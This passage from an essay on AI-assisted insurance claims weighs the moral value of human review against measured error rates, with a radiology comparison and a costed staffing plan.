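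The table mostly covers errors, so it can't be used to refute this moral argument. Someone who loses a career or a home may reasonably want a person to have considered their case, even if software would have been right slightly more often. But the argument doesn't support requiring human approval of every draft at the insurer. A committee can spend hours on each trainee, whereas a claims reviewer who approves 70 drafts a day and misses four in five errors is giving each case little consideration. If human consideration matters morally, the organisation has to allow enough time for it, which in practice means limiting it to important decisions.

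The case for putting people only where they improve the result has a different weakness. If the insurer counts only the errors people catch today, it will need fewer people each time the AI improves, and it will ignore the value of their practice and their ability to notice when the AI has got worse. The case is much stronger if the insurer counts those benefits too, but they are hard to measure, and a manager under pressure to cut costs can easily leave them out.

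The same dispute has come up in radiology. In *AI Reads First*, Blackstone (2026) describes two radiologists who want AI to do the paperwork and leave the images to people, and replies that "paperwork never missed a cancer". The MASAI results support Blackstone's view that AI should help with images, but they don't support removing the radiologist, because a radiologist still read every examination.

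The insurer can satisfy much of both prescriptions for less than it would cost to approve everything. If it used the AI checker, had people decide the 500 refusals that would otherwise go out unread, and gave everyone one practice day in ten, it would need 63 staff instead of 143. It would still release nearly 80 wrong decisions a day, and somebody would have to answer for treating the other unread claims as less consequential. Some customers can't afford to make up the difference when a windscreen payment is €150 too low, even if the error looks minor to the manager who sets the threshold.
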